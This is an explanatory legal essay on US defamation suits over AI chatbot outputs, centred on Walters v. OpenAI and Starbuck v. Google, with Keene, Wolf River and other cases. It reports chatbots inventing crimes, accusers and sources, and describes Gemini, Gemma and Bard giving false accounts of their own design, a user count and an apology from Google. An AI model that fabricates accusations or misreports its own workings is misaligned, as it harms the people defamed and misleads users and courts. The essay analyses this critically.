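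Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and therefore had to prove actual malice. Walters said his show reaches 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment. Under Georgia law the public controversy must exist before the defamation, and Walters reasonably objected that nobody had been arguing about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented it. His brief pointed out that the Enron controversy was about fraud, not about Enron's business of energy trading. OpenAI defined the controversy far more broadly, as the advocacy work of gun-rights groups, and Cason likewise looked to Walters's role as a commentator on gun rights. Under that approach, a well-known activist may have to prove actual malice even about a scandal that a model made up.

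OpenAI cited the warnings as proof of care, while Walters treated them as an admission that the company knew its system invented things and left it running anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Walters's brief compared the service to a neighborhood gossip who begins every story by saying it may not be true.

Cason rejected the comparison because knowing that a system makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular sentence is probably false. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the sentence Riehl received was probably false. OpenAI had gone further and argued that a plaintiff must identify the specific people at the company who acted with malice. Walters replied that this requirement would protect any company that took humans out of the process.

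### Damages

Walters testified that the output had not harmed him, and he had told friends that the lawsuit was bringing him "massive publicity". He therefore asked for presumed damages, which Georgia law allows without proof of loss when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Cason held that Walters's admission rebutted the presumption. She also treated the subject as a matter of public concern, so Walters would have had to prove actual malice to recover either presumed or punitive damages.

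Another reason punitive damages failed is that Walters had not asked for a correction before suing, as Georgia requires. He said a request would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not retract a statement made in a finished chat. This is plausible for one conversation with one reader, but OpenAI would at least have learned from a request that its model had produced a false accusation against him. Goldman argues on his blog that Walters should have dropped the suit as soon as he admitted he was unharmed, and that such a weak case offers only limited lessons.

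### Can a disclaimer prevent defamation?

The ruling on meaning matters most to other plaintiffs because warnings like OpenAI's are common, but lawyers disagree about how far it goes. The law firm Benesch reads it as holding that the disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that readers would take the output as fact. Quinn Emanuel, another firm, calls the grounds narrow because they depended on what this user knew. Cason's wording supports Quinn Emanuel's reading, since she wrote about "a reasonable user like Riehl" and cited his past experience alongside the warnings. Other judges can adopt either reading or neither. A Delaware court has since had to consider the decision in *Starbuck v. Google*.

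On the broad reading, AI outputs do not defame anyone because providers warn their users, and reasonable users who have been warned do not take outputs as fact.

The starting point is true of Riehl, whom OpenAI warned repeatedly. It is less clearly true of other people who may see an output, since a notice under a text box isn't carried over when a user copies the answer into an email. The person defamed also hasn't agreed to anything. In *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that users may be able to waive their own right to sue over bad information, but not a stranger's.

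The claim that readers who are warned don't believe the output is harder to defend. Volokh's colleague Orin Kerr once suggested that nobody who had tried ChatGPT could think its output was accurate. Volokh replied in *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk* by quoting OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4, where the company observed that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. Kerr's view is more plausible for a 2023 chatbot that pretended to read a link than for a system that is usually right. A warning under every answer also doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong.

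Even readers who doubt a statement can damage the person it describes. Defamation law has long held people liable for passing on a rumor, although the word "rumor" signals doubt. According to the Restatement, people who repeat a libel are liable even if they expressly deny believing it. Volokh gives the example of a newspaper that prints a false accusation of child abuse, which would be liable even if it added that the accusation might be inaccurate. The law does excuse some doubtful accusations, such as a warning to a friend that an employee may be a thief, but Volokh argues that nobody would need these exceptions if expressing doubt were enough to avoid liability.

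Labels such as "fiction" or "parody" are different because they deny that the text makes any factual claim, but even these do not always work. Walters cited a Georgia case, *Smith v. Stewart*, which held that calling a book a novel does not protect its author if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing real events. He also distinguished the cases OpenAI had cited on cautious wording. In one, the defendant had predicted that an audit "should prove" fraud, so the doubt was part of the statement. ChatGPT's sentences about Walters contained no such qualification.

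The comparison with rumor is imperfect, because a rumor suggests that somebody had grounds for it, while a reader who knows how language models work realizes that an output may have no source. Volokh answers that a person can be a reasonable reader without understanding the technology. That seems right for the general public, and it makes the disclaimer the weakest of Cason's reasons. ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link is a much better reason, because it bore directly on the summary that followed. Six months after the ruling, the UK Human Rights Blog stated that US law does not let AI companies rely on disclaimers. That is Volokh's position, but the blog's description of US law omits the one court that had credited disclaimers.

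The Harvard law professor John Goldberg mostly agreed with Volokh in a 2023 review of his work, but expected disclaimers to matter at a later stage. He thought they do not defeat a claim if a reasonable reader would still take the statement as fact, though they may make judges and juries doubt that anyone relied on the output or that it did much damage. In his view, a private plaintiff has a strong claim if she can prove that an employer asked a chatbot about her, received a false accusation and turned her down. A second private plaintiff, who learns from a friend that a certain question produces a falsehood about him but cannot show that anyone else has seen it, will struggle to win anything substantial. Walters was in a similar position to the second plaintiff, so a judge who followed Goldberg could have dismissed his case over damages without ruling on disclaimers.

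### Calvert's defense of the ruling

In AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Clay Calvert defended the decision for its practical effects. He argued that it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check chatbot output. If a newspaper prints a chatbot's falsehood without checking it, the victim can sue the newspaper, with better odds than in a suit against the AI company.

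This works well for journalists, who can be liable for what they publish. It helps Goldberg's job applicant much less, because the employer who believed the chatbot has published nothing. In *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, Volokh makes the same point about an unreliable gossip paper whose readers stop going to a doctor. The doctor cannot sue the readers for being gullible, so the law lets the doctor sue the paper.

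Calvert's point about incentives also fits the negligence ruling better than the ruling on meaning. A company that can escape negligence liability only by taking reasonable care has a reason to reduce errors, but if a warning alone prevents an output from being defamatory, the company has no legal reason to improve the model once it has written the warning.

Cason worried about the opposite danger, that nobody could operate a language model if every error led to liability. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh accepts that companies might respond to negligence claims by saying less about real people, even when the information is accurate, and that legal bills would hurt new companies most. A reporter can take extra care over a story about a private person, but a model may not be able to tell reliably who is private. Still, courts let people sue the makers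 of other new products, including driverless cars, despite similar objections. Volokh thinks Congress or the courts could reasonably decide to treat AI differently, but that this would change the law, since existing rules support at least some claims.

### A reader with no background, and a tool sold as reliable

Suppose a hiring manager who has never heard of the Second Amendment Foundation sees ChatGPT's paragraph about Walters. She has neither the press release nor the complaint, and she has never caught a chatbot inventing things. Only Cason's point about the general warnings still applies. If the manager sees the entire chat, she also sees ChatGPT claim to have read a link that it had just said it could not open, and a judge might still call that a warning sign. If she sees only the paragraph, it looks like an ordinary statement about a lawsuit, and a jury should probably decide how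 she would understand it.

Walters would still lose, because the manager's ignorance is not evidence of actual malice. An accountant with no public profile would have a better chance in Walters's place. She would need to prove only negligence, and if she lost her job, she would have the damages that Walters lacked. She would still need an expert witness, which Walters did not have.

Walters argued that ChatGPT was a research tool, and that people do not read research tools as fiction. The argument failed for a general chatbot that repeatedly warned of errors. It would be much stronger against a company that sold the same model to newsrooms as a reliable research tool that reads court filings and reports what they contain. The company would be advertising the summaries as fact, and a sentence in the terms of use could hardly undo that.

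The seller might answer that professionals know they have to check the output. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) cites an older Stanford study in which specialized legal tools that draw on a document database gave false outputs almost 20% of the time. But a seller that knew of such figures and still advertised reliability would have trouble blaming its customers for believing the advertising. The promise of reliability would also help the plaintiff prove negligence, since a reasonable company selling a service that reads filings would make the software stop when it cannot open one. A public figure would still have to prove actual malice.

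## What must the company have known? Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, alleges in his defamation suit that people at Google knew its AI was producing falsehoods about him because he had been complaining to them for almost two years. Mark Walters could not make that allegation. On 24 July 2026, Delaware Superior Court judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

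A public figure suing a newspaper can question the reporter and the editor about what they believed when they printed the article, but a chatbot's answer has no reporter or editor to question. In disputes over automated trading, judges have asked what the programmer knew, but that approach suits software that follows rules its programmer wrote better than it suits a chatbot. Someone suing an AI company may instead try to show that an employee designed the model to defame him, or learned that it was defaming him and left it running. Starbuck alleges both in his suit against Google.

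### Two years of complaints

In December 2023 Starbuck discovered that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was describing him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer. According to his complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), Bard cited articles, videos and books that did not exist in support of this, and produced arguments for putting him to death. On 13 December he posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and asked for a correction. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who knew two engineers on the project, contacted him the same day, and he emailed her the details.

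Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini service in February 2024. Later that month Starbuck tagged Pichai again, along with Jack Krawczyk, a senior director at Bard. Krawczyk then followed Starbuck on X. Sonnenberg wrote to say that she had tried to help and had just resigned. Starbuck gives few details about the next seventeen months. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 his lawyers sent Google written notices about the defamation, and Google's legal department received them.

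The suit itself covers 22 outputs from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Nine contained accusations of sexual misconduct against Starbuck or reports of such accusations, and one of the nine concerned the rape of a minor. Four placed him at or near the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, when he was in Tennessee, and three concerned stalking and restraining orders. The other six included allegations about the abuse of a nanny, a false claim of military service, and a shooting in a Nashville parking lot. Most of the 22 came from Gemma, another Google chatbot, which named accusers who do not exist and cited a nonexistent *Rolling Stone* article. Google does not argue that any of the outputs is true.

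None of the 22 statements came from Bard, although Claims Journal (2026) reported the ruling as one about Bard. On the day Starbuck sued, a Google spokesperson said his claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations "that we addressed in 2023" (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*). The Bard episode matters only as evidence of what Google knew by the time the later outputs appeared.

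Starbuck had already sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot said he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) described the disputed text as content that "feels authored, although no human wrote it". Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck then advised the company on AI bias. The settlement left Meta's state of mind undecided.

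### How little Starbuck had to allege

Delaware sets an unusually low threshold for a complaint. A claim survives if the plaintiff could conceivably win on the facts alleged, even if a win is not probable. Federal courts set a higher bar by requiring the claim to be plausible. A Delaware judge also accepts vague allegations as long as the defendant can tell what the claim is about.

Google cited two earlier Delaware decisions to argue that defamation suits must meet a higher standard. Adams traced the idea to federal cases and declined to adopt it. Google also argued that Starbuck had to plead actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. She replied that this standard applies to proving malice after discovery, and that Delaware's rules let a plaintiff allege malice in general terms. Volokh and Bambauer, discussing the case a week later, also attributed the result partly to the state's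 permissive rules.

Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory. It contested publication, actual malice and damages, but did not raise Section 230. Judge Adams said she took no position on whether defamation claims over AI outputs are viable in general, so the opinion gives little help to a plaintiff whose opponent disputes attribution or claims immunity.

### Publication and the 2,843,917 users

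Google said that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 outputs. He alleged that his children and colleagues had, and he described two strangers. One woman had asked him whether several women had really accused him, after a member of her mothers' group pulled up a biography generated by Google's AI. Another person had read something on Google AI that led him to believe Starbuck had joined the Capitol riot. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name these people yet. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that they would eventually have to be found and questioned under oath.

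Starbuck had not said which output either stranger saw. Adams relied instead on a response Gemini had generated when a user asked about the problem. According to that response, Gemini had delivered false information about Starbuck to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users". Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this statement while claiming that its AI habitually produced falsehoods. Adams answered that the AI need not have been wrong every time and might have tracked its users and counted them correctly. If millions of people had received some falsehood about Starbuck, she could infer that a few had received the ones at issue.

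That was a generous inference. A language model has no access to the number of other conversations a service has held unless the provider connects it to those records, and Starbuck does not allege that Google did. A seven-digit figure introduced by "approximately" looks more like an invention than a count. Google's logs should be much better evidence, and Starbuck can request them in discovery.

Google also relied on *Walters*, where the only reader had not believed the output. Adams replied that Delaware law does not require a reader to believe a defamatory statement, as long as a reader would understand its defamatory meaning. She put off the question of disclaimers because she did not know which warnings, if any, the people who read about Starbuck had seen.

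### Whose knowledge counts

The parties agreed for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to show actual malice. When the defendant is a company, he must prove that the particular people in the organization who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind or, in the traditional phrase, that it was "brought home" to them.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that articles in its own files would have exposed. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove the newspaper knew of the errors, because the employees responsible for the advertisement had not checked them. A plaintiff therefore cannot prove that a company knew a statement was false just by combining facts held in different parts of the company. Google's search engine could presumably have shown that nobody had reported a rape accusation against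 Starbuck, but that does not mean an employee responsible for the AI's output knew the accusation was false.

The responsible people are usually easy to identify at a newspaper, but at an AI company they could be the engineers who trained the model, the managers who released it, or the staff who handle complaints about its outputs. Google argued that Starbuck's lawyers had notified its legal department and not the engineers responsible. Adams found no binding case that required Starbuck to contact the engineers directly, and she could not yet rule out that the legal department included people responsible for "policing" the outputs. She observed that creating and managing such a system is a team effort, and there are few precedents on how the rule applies to it.

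If responsibility belongs to whoever composed the words, no human at Google is responsible, but if it belongs to whoever could have stopped them, an employee who read the complaint and had the authority to act might be. Adams did not choose between these views, but the winning case she imagined for Starbuck involved employees who police the outputs.

Even on the second view, Starbuck needs someone who had both knowledge and responsibility. Sonnenberg knew about the Bard outputs, but she was an early tester who could not get them fixed. Krawczyk held a senior post at Bard, but following Starbuck on X does not prove that he read the complaints or believed them.

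Since defendants seldom admit to malice, judges let plaintiffs prove it with circumstantial evidence, such as a motive to defame, a wildly improbable story, a refusal to retract, or fabrication. Adams therefore counted the fabricated sources in Starbuck's favor. But fabrication is strong evidence against a reporter because reporters know when they have made something up. A model can make up a source without any employee knowing until someone reports it.

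### The chatbot's account of its own design

Starbuck's most dramatic evidence is Gemini's own output. A reply to a user on 9 September 2025 attributed the falsehoods to "a deliberate, engineered bias" intended to damage people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Later output added that the executives wanted to silence a critic of their censorship policies.

If this statement was accurate, Adams reasoned, Google had set out to hurt Starbuck's reputation. Google said manipulative prompts had produced the statement, but she could not assume that without drawing an inference in Google's favor. She also thought the system might be able to review its own programming and report on it correctly, since there was no evidence yet about what it can do. She called the theory sensational but left it to be tested in discovery.

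When Starbuck filed the case, Volokh called the chatbots' supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubted that they were evidence of anything (*Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). He also pointed out that the malice has to be Google's, not the AI's.

Volokh's view is better. Courts let plaintiffs use some of an employee's statements against the employer, partly because employees tend to know what happens at work. Gemini's only possible source of information about the executives' motives was text it had been trained on or could look up, and Starbuck identifies no such text. In a conversation about its false statements, a system that predicts likely words can easily produce a story about who ordered them, even if no one did.

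Other answers that Starbuck quotes show how unreliable these accounts are. A Bard answer stated that Google had acknowledged its error and apologized, which he says never happened. A Gemma answer withdrew the accusations of sexual abuse and replaced them with accusations of workplace mistreatment, but Gemma then produced the sexual accusations again. Gemini's statement that it tended to fabricate information about Starbuck was apparently correct, but it could have come from the conversation. Its explanation of why Google built it that way would need support from other evidence, such as internal emails or training instructions.

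One incident in the complaint suggests a better way to look for bias. According to the complaint, Bard wrote arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to argue that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the Democratic congresswoman, should be put to death for offending people. An expert could run many such pairs of prompts, with the same wording and names from both parties. A consistent difference would be evidence that the model treats people unequally, though it could come from the training text without anyone having intended it. Meta's chatbot also placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot, which is hard to explain by the politics of Google's executives.

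### Telling the company about a falsehood

The complaints to Google are a more promising way to prove actual malice. Actual malice depends on the publisher's state of mind at the time of publication, so a complaint about a newspaper article usually comes too late to prove it. A chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks, so a complaint about one answer can show what the company knew before it published the next. The Volokh Conspiracy treats this as the serious part of the case, because Starbuck alleges that Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements while its AI was still producing them.

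Adams described how Starbuck might prove what Google knew. The legal notices might have identified the accusations he is suing over and reached the employees who police the outputs, and those employees might have done nothing when they could have acted. She could only describe possibilities because neither side had given her the notices, so she did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. The earlier posts on X were weaker evidence because they concerned different accusations by an older chatbot, Bard. She kept them in the case because Google had merged Bard with Gemini, so the two might share a defect.

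She did not discuss a problem with the dates. Both notices came before the first of the 22 outputs, so Starbuck's lawyers could not have quoted any of those outputs. The lawyers could have reported earlier versions of the same accusations, which the later outputs then repeated. But if the notices dealt only with Richard Spencer, Google could hardly have known from them that its AI would invent a shooting in October.

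How much a complaint proves therefore depends on how closely it matches the chatbot's later statements. Everyone at Google knows that its models sometimes hallucinate, but under the reasoning in *Walters* that is not enough. An employee who confirms that a man is not a murderer, and could stop the chatbot from calling him one but doesn't, would have trouble denying recklessness. Starbuck's case may fall between these two. He can argue that anyone who knew Google's models kept falsely accusing him of crimes must have suspected that the next accusation would be false too. Google can answer that a few reports do not show how often its models are wrong about him.

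Google could also argue that people deny true accusations as well as false ones, so an employee cannot tell from a denial alone whether the accusation is true. That is a good reply to a complaint that offers only a denial, but a poor one to a complaint that Google can check in a minute, such as one pointing out that the cited article does not exist. A company would not be safe if it arranged for nobody to read complaints, either. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can support a finding of actual malice.

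A second suit against Google may be a clearer test. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) describes the case of James Keene. He was serving ten years for a drug conspiracy when he agreed to inform on a suspected serial killer for the FBI, and his memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. In May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews allegedly stated that he was serving a life sentence, and one stated that it was for murdering three women. Keene complained three times, and he says Google apologized each time and blamed an AI error. On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let the suit proceed on three of the four overviews. He thought someone looking up a fact on Google had much less reason for doubt than the journalist in *Walters*.

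Keene filed an amended complaint a month later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he is a public figure and must prove actual malice. One of the 2025 overviews had stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. He alleges that an overview on 15 June 2026, about a year after he complained, repeated this almost word for word. If Google did apologize, it will also have difficulty claiming that it doubted him. An apology from a Google employee is far better evidence than the one Bard invented for Starbuck, but Keene must still connect it to somebody responsible for the overviews. Some of his newer examples are weaker. An overview that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" did not repeat the original falsehood, and he had pleaded guilty to a drug offense.

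### What could Google have corrected?

Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have solved the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required a complaint to do this. But her example of a winning case assumed that Google's employees could act, so the parties will probably have to argue later about whether they could. Neither side has yet presented evidence on how well any correction works.

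Getting a chatbot to retract a statement achieves little, as Gemma's behavior showed, because a correction in one conversation does not usually change the model that answers the next user.

A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it is probably the quickest remedy to install. If it looked for particular sentences, it would miss most variations, and these outputs varied constantly, naming Caitlin Eskew, Brittany McPhail, Heather Montgomery and many others as accusers. Blocking every answer that mentions Robby Starbuck would be more reliable, but users would lose accurate information about him and anyone who shares his name. Google could block only the answers that connect him with a crime, but that would also hide a true report if prosecutors ever charged him.

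Google could also make the chatbot search for sources and state only what they support. Starbuck alleges that competing chatbots already consult sources, and that they refused to repeat Google's accusations when asked about them. Checking that cited pages exist would have caught many of the outputs about him, because the links were dead or led somewhere irrelevant. The same check would have missed the overviews about Keene, which linked to a real Wikipedia article that did not contain the accusations. The software would have to compare the answer with the page to catch those, which the Munich court thought Google could do. If a language model makes the comparison, it will make some mistakes.

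Engineers can retrain the model itself, either on correct information about a person or to decline when it has no source for an accusation. Retraining takes longer than adding a filter, may fail when a user words the question differently, and may need repeating for the next model. If Google did deal with Bard's hallucinations in 2023, as its spokesperson said, the 2025 outputs suggest that the repair did not prevent new ones in later models. Google also lets developers download Gemma, and a repair on Google's own servers does not change those copies.

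Each method can fail, so a falsehood that comes back after a complaint does not by itself prove malice. An employee who installed a filter that turned out to be too narrow may have been careless, but did try to prevent the falsehood. Making no attempt to block a specific accusation, despite knowing about it and being able to block it, is much closer to reckless disregard. Google's records of what it did after each complaint may therefore matter more than anything its chatbots wrote about themselves.

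### Damages and what comes next

Finally, Google argued that Starbuck had not alleged any real harm. He lives in Tennessee, where courts do not presume damages in defamation cases. Delaware, however, does not require proof of financial loss for certain serious accusations. Adams did not have to decide which state's law applied, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck had said he feared that someone who believed the outputs would attack him or his family. He had received death threats, and he mentioned the assassination in September 2025 of Charlie Kirk, another conservative commentator. At trial, Google will probably ask how much of that fear came from its chatbots and how much from threats he already faced as an activist.

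Starbuck is asking for more than $15 million and an order to stop Google's AI from repeating the statements. The case can now move to discovery, and Google can raise its arguments again once there is evidence. Volokh's running list of his posts on AI libel suits showed no later decision in the case in mid-November 2026, but the list is incomplete, since it omitted the September ruling in Keene's case.

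## Proving readers, losses and a remedy in defamation cases

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* the judge let the suit proceed although Starbuck had not yet identified the strangers who read Google's false outputs about him. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor suing Google in Minnesota, says it can identify customers who read a false AI Overview and then cancelled their contracts.

### Wolf River Electric's cancelled contracts

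In late 2024, Wolf River's sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancellations. According to *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, The Star's reprint of a New York Times report, former customers said they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company.

Wolf River Electric, whose legal name is LTL LED, LLC, sued Google in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025). Its complaint quotes an AI overview that employees found around 2 September 2024, which described Wolf River as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" for misleading customers and hiding fees. None of the four pages the overview cited reported a suit against Wolf River. Two concerned a real 2022 suit against other solar companies and did not mention Wolf River, and the others were a newspaper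 article about hidden fees in solar sales and a customer's review. Some overviews also advised readers to contact the attorney general's office, and the company says several customers filed complaints there as a result.

The complaint lists losses from nine days in March 2025. One customer cancelled a $39,680 contract because of lawsuits he had found on Google, and a prospective customer turned down a $26,400 proposal. Another customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the accusation was false. A non-profit then dropped solar and lighting projects worth about $174,000. These deals add up to roughly $390,000.

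Wolf River is claiming far more than that. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a letter, served with the complaint, that put the damage for 2024 at $24.7 million. By June 2025 the company estimated its damage at between $110 million and $210 million. None of the itemized losses dates from 2024, and employees discovered the overview only in September of that year. To recover such sums, Wolf River would have to show how many people chose another installer without telling the company why, perhaps by comparing its sales with those of earlier years and of competitors. Google could answer that some of them did so because of genuine bad reviews.

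The size of the claim also decided which court will hear the case. A defendant from another state can move a suit to federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake, but only within 30 days of when it could first have known this. Large companies often prefer federal court, partly because they fear local bias. Google moved the case on 9 June 2025. On 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that this was too late because Google had received the letter claiming $24.7 million on 14 March. He returned the case to the state court in Ramsey County without considering whether the overviews were defamatory. The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), found no report of a state-court ruling on the merits as of 15 November 2026.

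### Why named customers matter

Wolf River appears to be a private figure, so it would have to prove only negligence. Before suing, it tried Google's correction tools without success. Google told the New York Times that it fixed the problem quickly once it found out. But in November 2025, eight months after the suit began, The Star reported that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still brought up the false claim about a lawsuit. A jury could treat Google's failure to remove it as carelessness. A public figure would also have to connect the false claim to what a particular employee knew.

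Wolf River's customers can help prove several elements of its claim. A person who cancels a contract over a lawsuit has evidently read about it, believed it and acted on it, whereas the only reader in *Walters* made a phone call and learned that the story was false. Google may argue that the customers could have followed the links. That argument failed at an early stage of *Keene v. Google*, the suit over a false life sentence. Reason reports that the judge found nothing in Google's precedents suggesting that a link to a correct source cures a false statement. He also thought that citations make an overview look like a summary of verified facts, which gives readers less reason to check.

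Proof of loss also affects how much Wolf River can recover. Its letter included a claim for presumed damages. A state's lawsuit over consumer fraud is probably a matter of public concern, so under *Gertz* Wolf River would have to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages. It would only have to prove negligence to recover for the cancelled contracts, because they are actual injury.

Google will still want to question each customer. The non-profit mentioned "several lawsuits in the last year" involving the attorney general's office, but it may have heard this from someone else, because Wolf River's chief executive says competitors repeat the accusation to potential clients. Another customer sent a salesperson a screenshot of the overview, which is strong evidence of what the customer read. Wolf River alleges that this customer, like the others, left because of Google, but its complaint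 includes no contract or price for the lost business.

James Keene also has named readers, but they are less helpful. The overviews said he was serving life without parole, and the people who saw them were family, friends and acquaintances, who presumably know he is not in prison. They may be enough to prove publication, but a television producer who dropped a project with him would be much better evidence of harm. According to Bot Mutiny, his amended complaint leaves his specific financial losses to be determined. In its opening pages he sues for at least $2.5 million, but he later seeks general damages of apparently at least $250 million, without explaining the difference.

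The Star quotes Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, who expects few if any of these suits to reach trial. She thinks AI companies will settle the ones they could lose, because a verdict against one of them could encourage many more claims. If she is right, courts may rarely decide the strongest cases.

### Invented, merged and overstated accusations

Some plaintiffs sue over accusations that have no apparent source. In *Murray v. Alphabet*, which reached federal court in May 2026, a Utah man alleges that an AI Overview accused him of sex crimes. He says the allegations appear nowhere else, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* Such a plaintiff can usually prove falsity, and the provider cannot attribute the accusation to another author.

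Keene's case looks similar, since the Wikipedia page that Google cited did not contain the accusations. Here, though, a likely explanation for the error is that the model gave Keene the sentence of Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer he informed on. Hall is serving life in Butner, North Carolina, where one overview placed Keene.

*Battle v. Microsoft* is a clearer example of two people merged into one. Microsoft's Bing search engine combined information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with the record of Jeffrey Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. The information about each man was accurate, but Bing falsely connected them. A federal court in Maryland ordered arbitration in October 2024. Arbitration is private, so the outcome may never become public and will not guide other judges. Many providers include arbitration clauses in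 their terms of use, so a libel victim who has an account may lose the right to sue in court, even if a stranger asked the question that produced the libel.

The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges a more concrete loss. According to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, he alleges that an AI overview confused him with a sex offender who shares his surname, and that he found out when a First Nation cancelled his concert. He sued in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million.

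Sergii Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and Grok exaggerated the contents of real documents. The SEC, the US securities regulator, had accused him and his company of raising about $600,000 through an unregistered and fraudulent sale of crypto tokens. A federal court found that he had broken the registration rules but left the fraud accusations for trial. He then settled for $100,000 without admitting or denying them. Both AIs allegedly reported that a court had found him responsible for deception or fraud, and continued to do so after he told both companies about the error. Volokh points out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* that people often bring this sort of claim against newspapers.

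Much of the output about Grybniak was true, which weakens his case. Defamation law overlooks inaccuracies that do not make a statement appreciably more damaging, so he must persuade the court that readers think worse of a man whom a court has found liable for fraud than of one who settled with the SEC. Many readers probably do, but it will be harder to show that an investor turned him down because of that difference, since anyone who looked him up could also have found the SEC's press release about the settlement.

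Volokh counted Grybniak's June 2026 suits against Google and X as the eighth and ninth defamation suits over AI output in US courts. The New York Times had counted at least six in November 2025. The table lists nine, though Volokh's nine may be slightly different.

| Suit | Error alleged | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Invented embezzlement case | OpenAI won summary judgment, May 2025 |
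| *Battle v. Microsoft* | Two men merged | Court ordered arbitration, October 2024 |
| *LTL LED v. Google* (Wolf River) | Company added to a real suit against others | Back in state court, January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | False role in the Capitol riot | Settled, August 2025 |
| *Keene v. Google* | False life sentence | Most of the claim survived a motion to dismiss, September 2026; amended in October |
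| *Starbuck v. Google* | Invented crimes | Judge denied motion to dismiss, July 2026 |
| *Murray v. Alphabet* | Invented sex-crime allegations | Moved to federal court, May 2026 |
| Grybniak's suits against Google and X (two) | Settlement described as a court finding of fraud | Filed, June 2026 |

*Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) also discusses *Mecum Auctions v. Trustpilot*, a suit against a review website. Including it would raise the count from nine to ten. Volokh's index of posts shows no higher number since June, but suits in state courts are easy to miss, so nine is best read as a minimum. None of these suits is known to have reached a jury.

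### Showing what a reader saw

An AI output can differ between users and from one minute to the next, whereas readers of a newspaper article normally all see the same text, and libraries keep copies. Wolf River's lawyers printed the full web address of each search in their complaint, but an address does not preserve the answer. Two of the addresses are for the same query, "wolf river electric lawsuit", yet one overview described a current lawsuit and the other a suit filed in 2022.

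What else appeared on the screen can matter as much as the words, so a screenshot that cuts off the bottom of the page cannot settle a dispute over whether readers saw a warning. Google told the court in Keene's case that every overview carries a warning about mistakes. Keene replied that his lawyer's test searches showed none. Wolf River alleges that the overviews about it had a notice that AI "is experimental", but that readers saw it only if they clicked "Show more".

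Providers also suspect plaintiffs of coaxing the output. Google's spokesperson told the New York Times, about Starbuck's suit, that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading. Keeping the question along with the answer therefore helps a plaintiff respond to this charge. Wolf River is in a good position because Google's autocomplete suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". To show that other people were looking for the lawsuit, Wolf River cites a Google help page that says these suggestions reflect real searches. That is reasonable evidence that other people searched, but it doesn't show which answer they received.

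The provider's logs could show how many people saw an accusation, how it was worded, and whether a warning appeared. Plaintiffs can demand these records in discovery, but the company may have routinely deleted them by then, so it is worth sending a preservation letter as soon as a lawsuit looks likely. The logs may also weaken the plaintiff's case by showing that most of the searches came from the company's own staff looking for the error.

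### Orders against a system that rewords its answers

Wolf River also seeks an injunction and a declaration that the statements are unlawful, arguing in its complaint that search engines won't remove material without a court order. A newspaper could comply with a removal order by deleting an article, but Google may have no fixed text to delete because it can generate a different overview for the next search.

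American judges are reluctant to forbid speech. Many will do so only after a court has found a particular statement false, and the order must be specific enough for the defendant to know what it prohibits. Such an order is difficult to write when the statements vary from one output to the next, as they did in the overviews about Wolf River. One overview dated the attorney general's suit to April 2022. Another dated it to March 2024 and listed Wolf River among solar lenders, although it is not a lender. A third suggested that the company had been part of settlements returning over $300,000 to consumers, and a fourth that the authorities were investigating its legitimacy.

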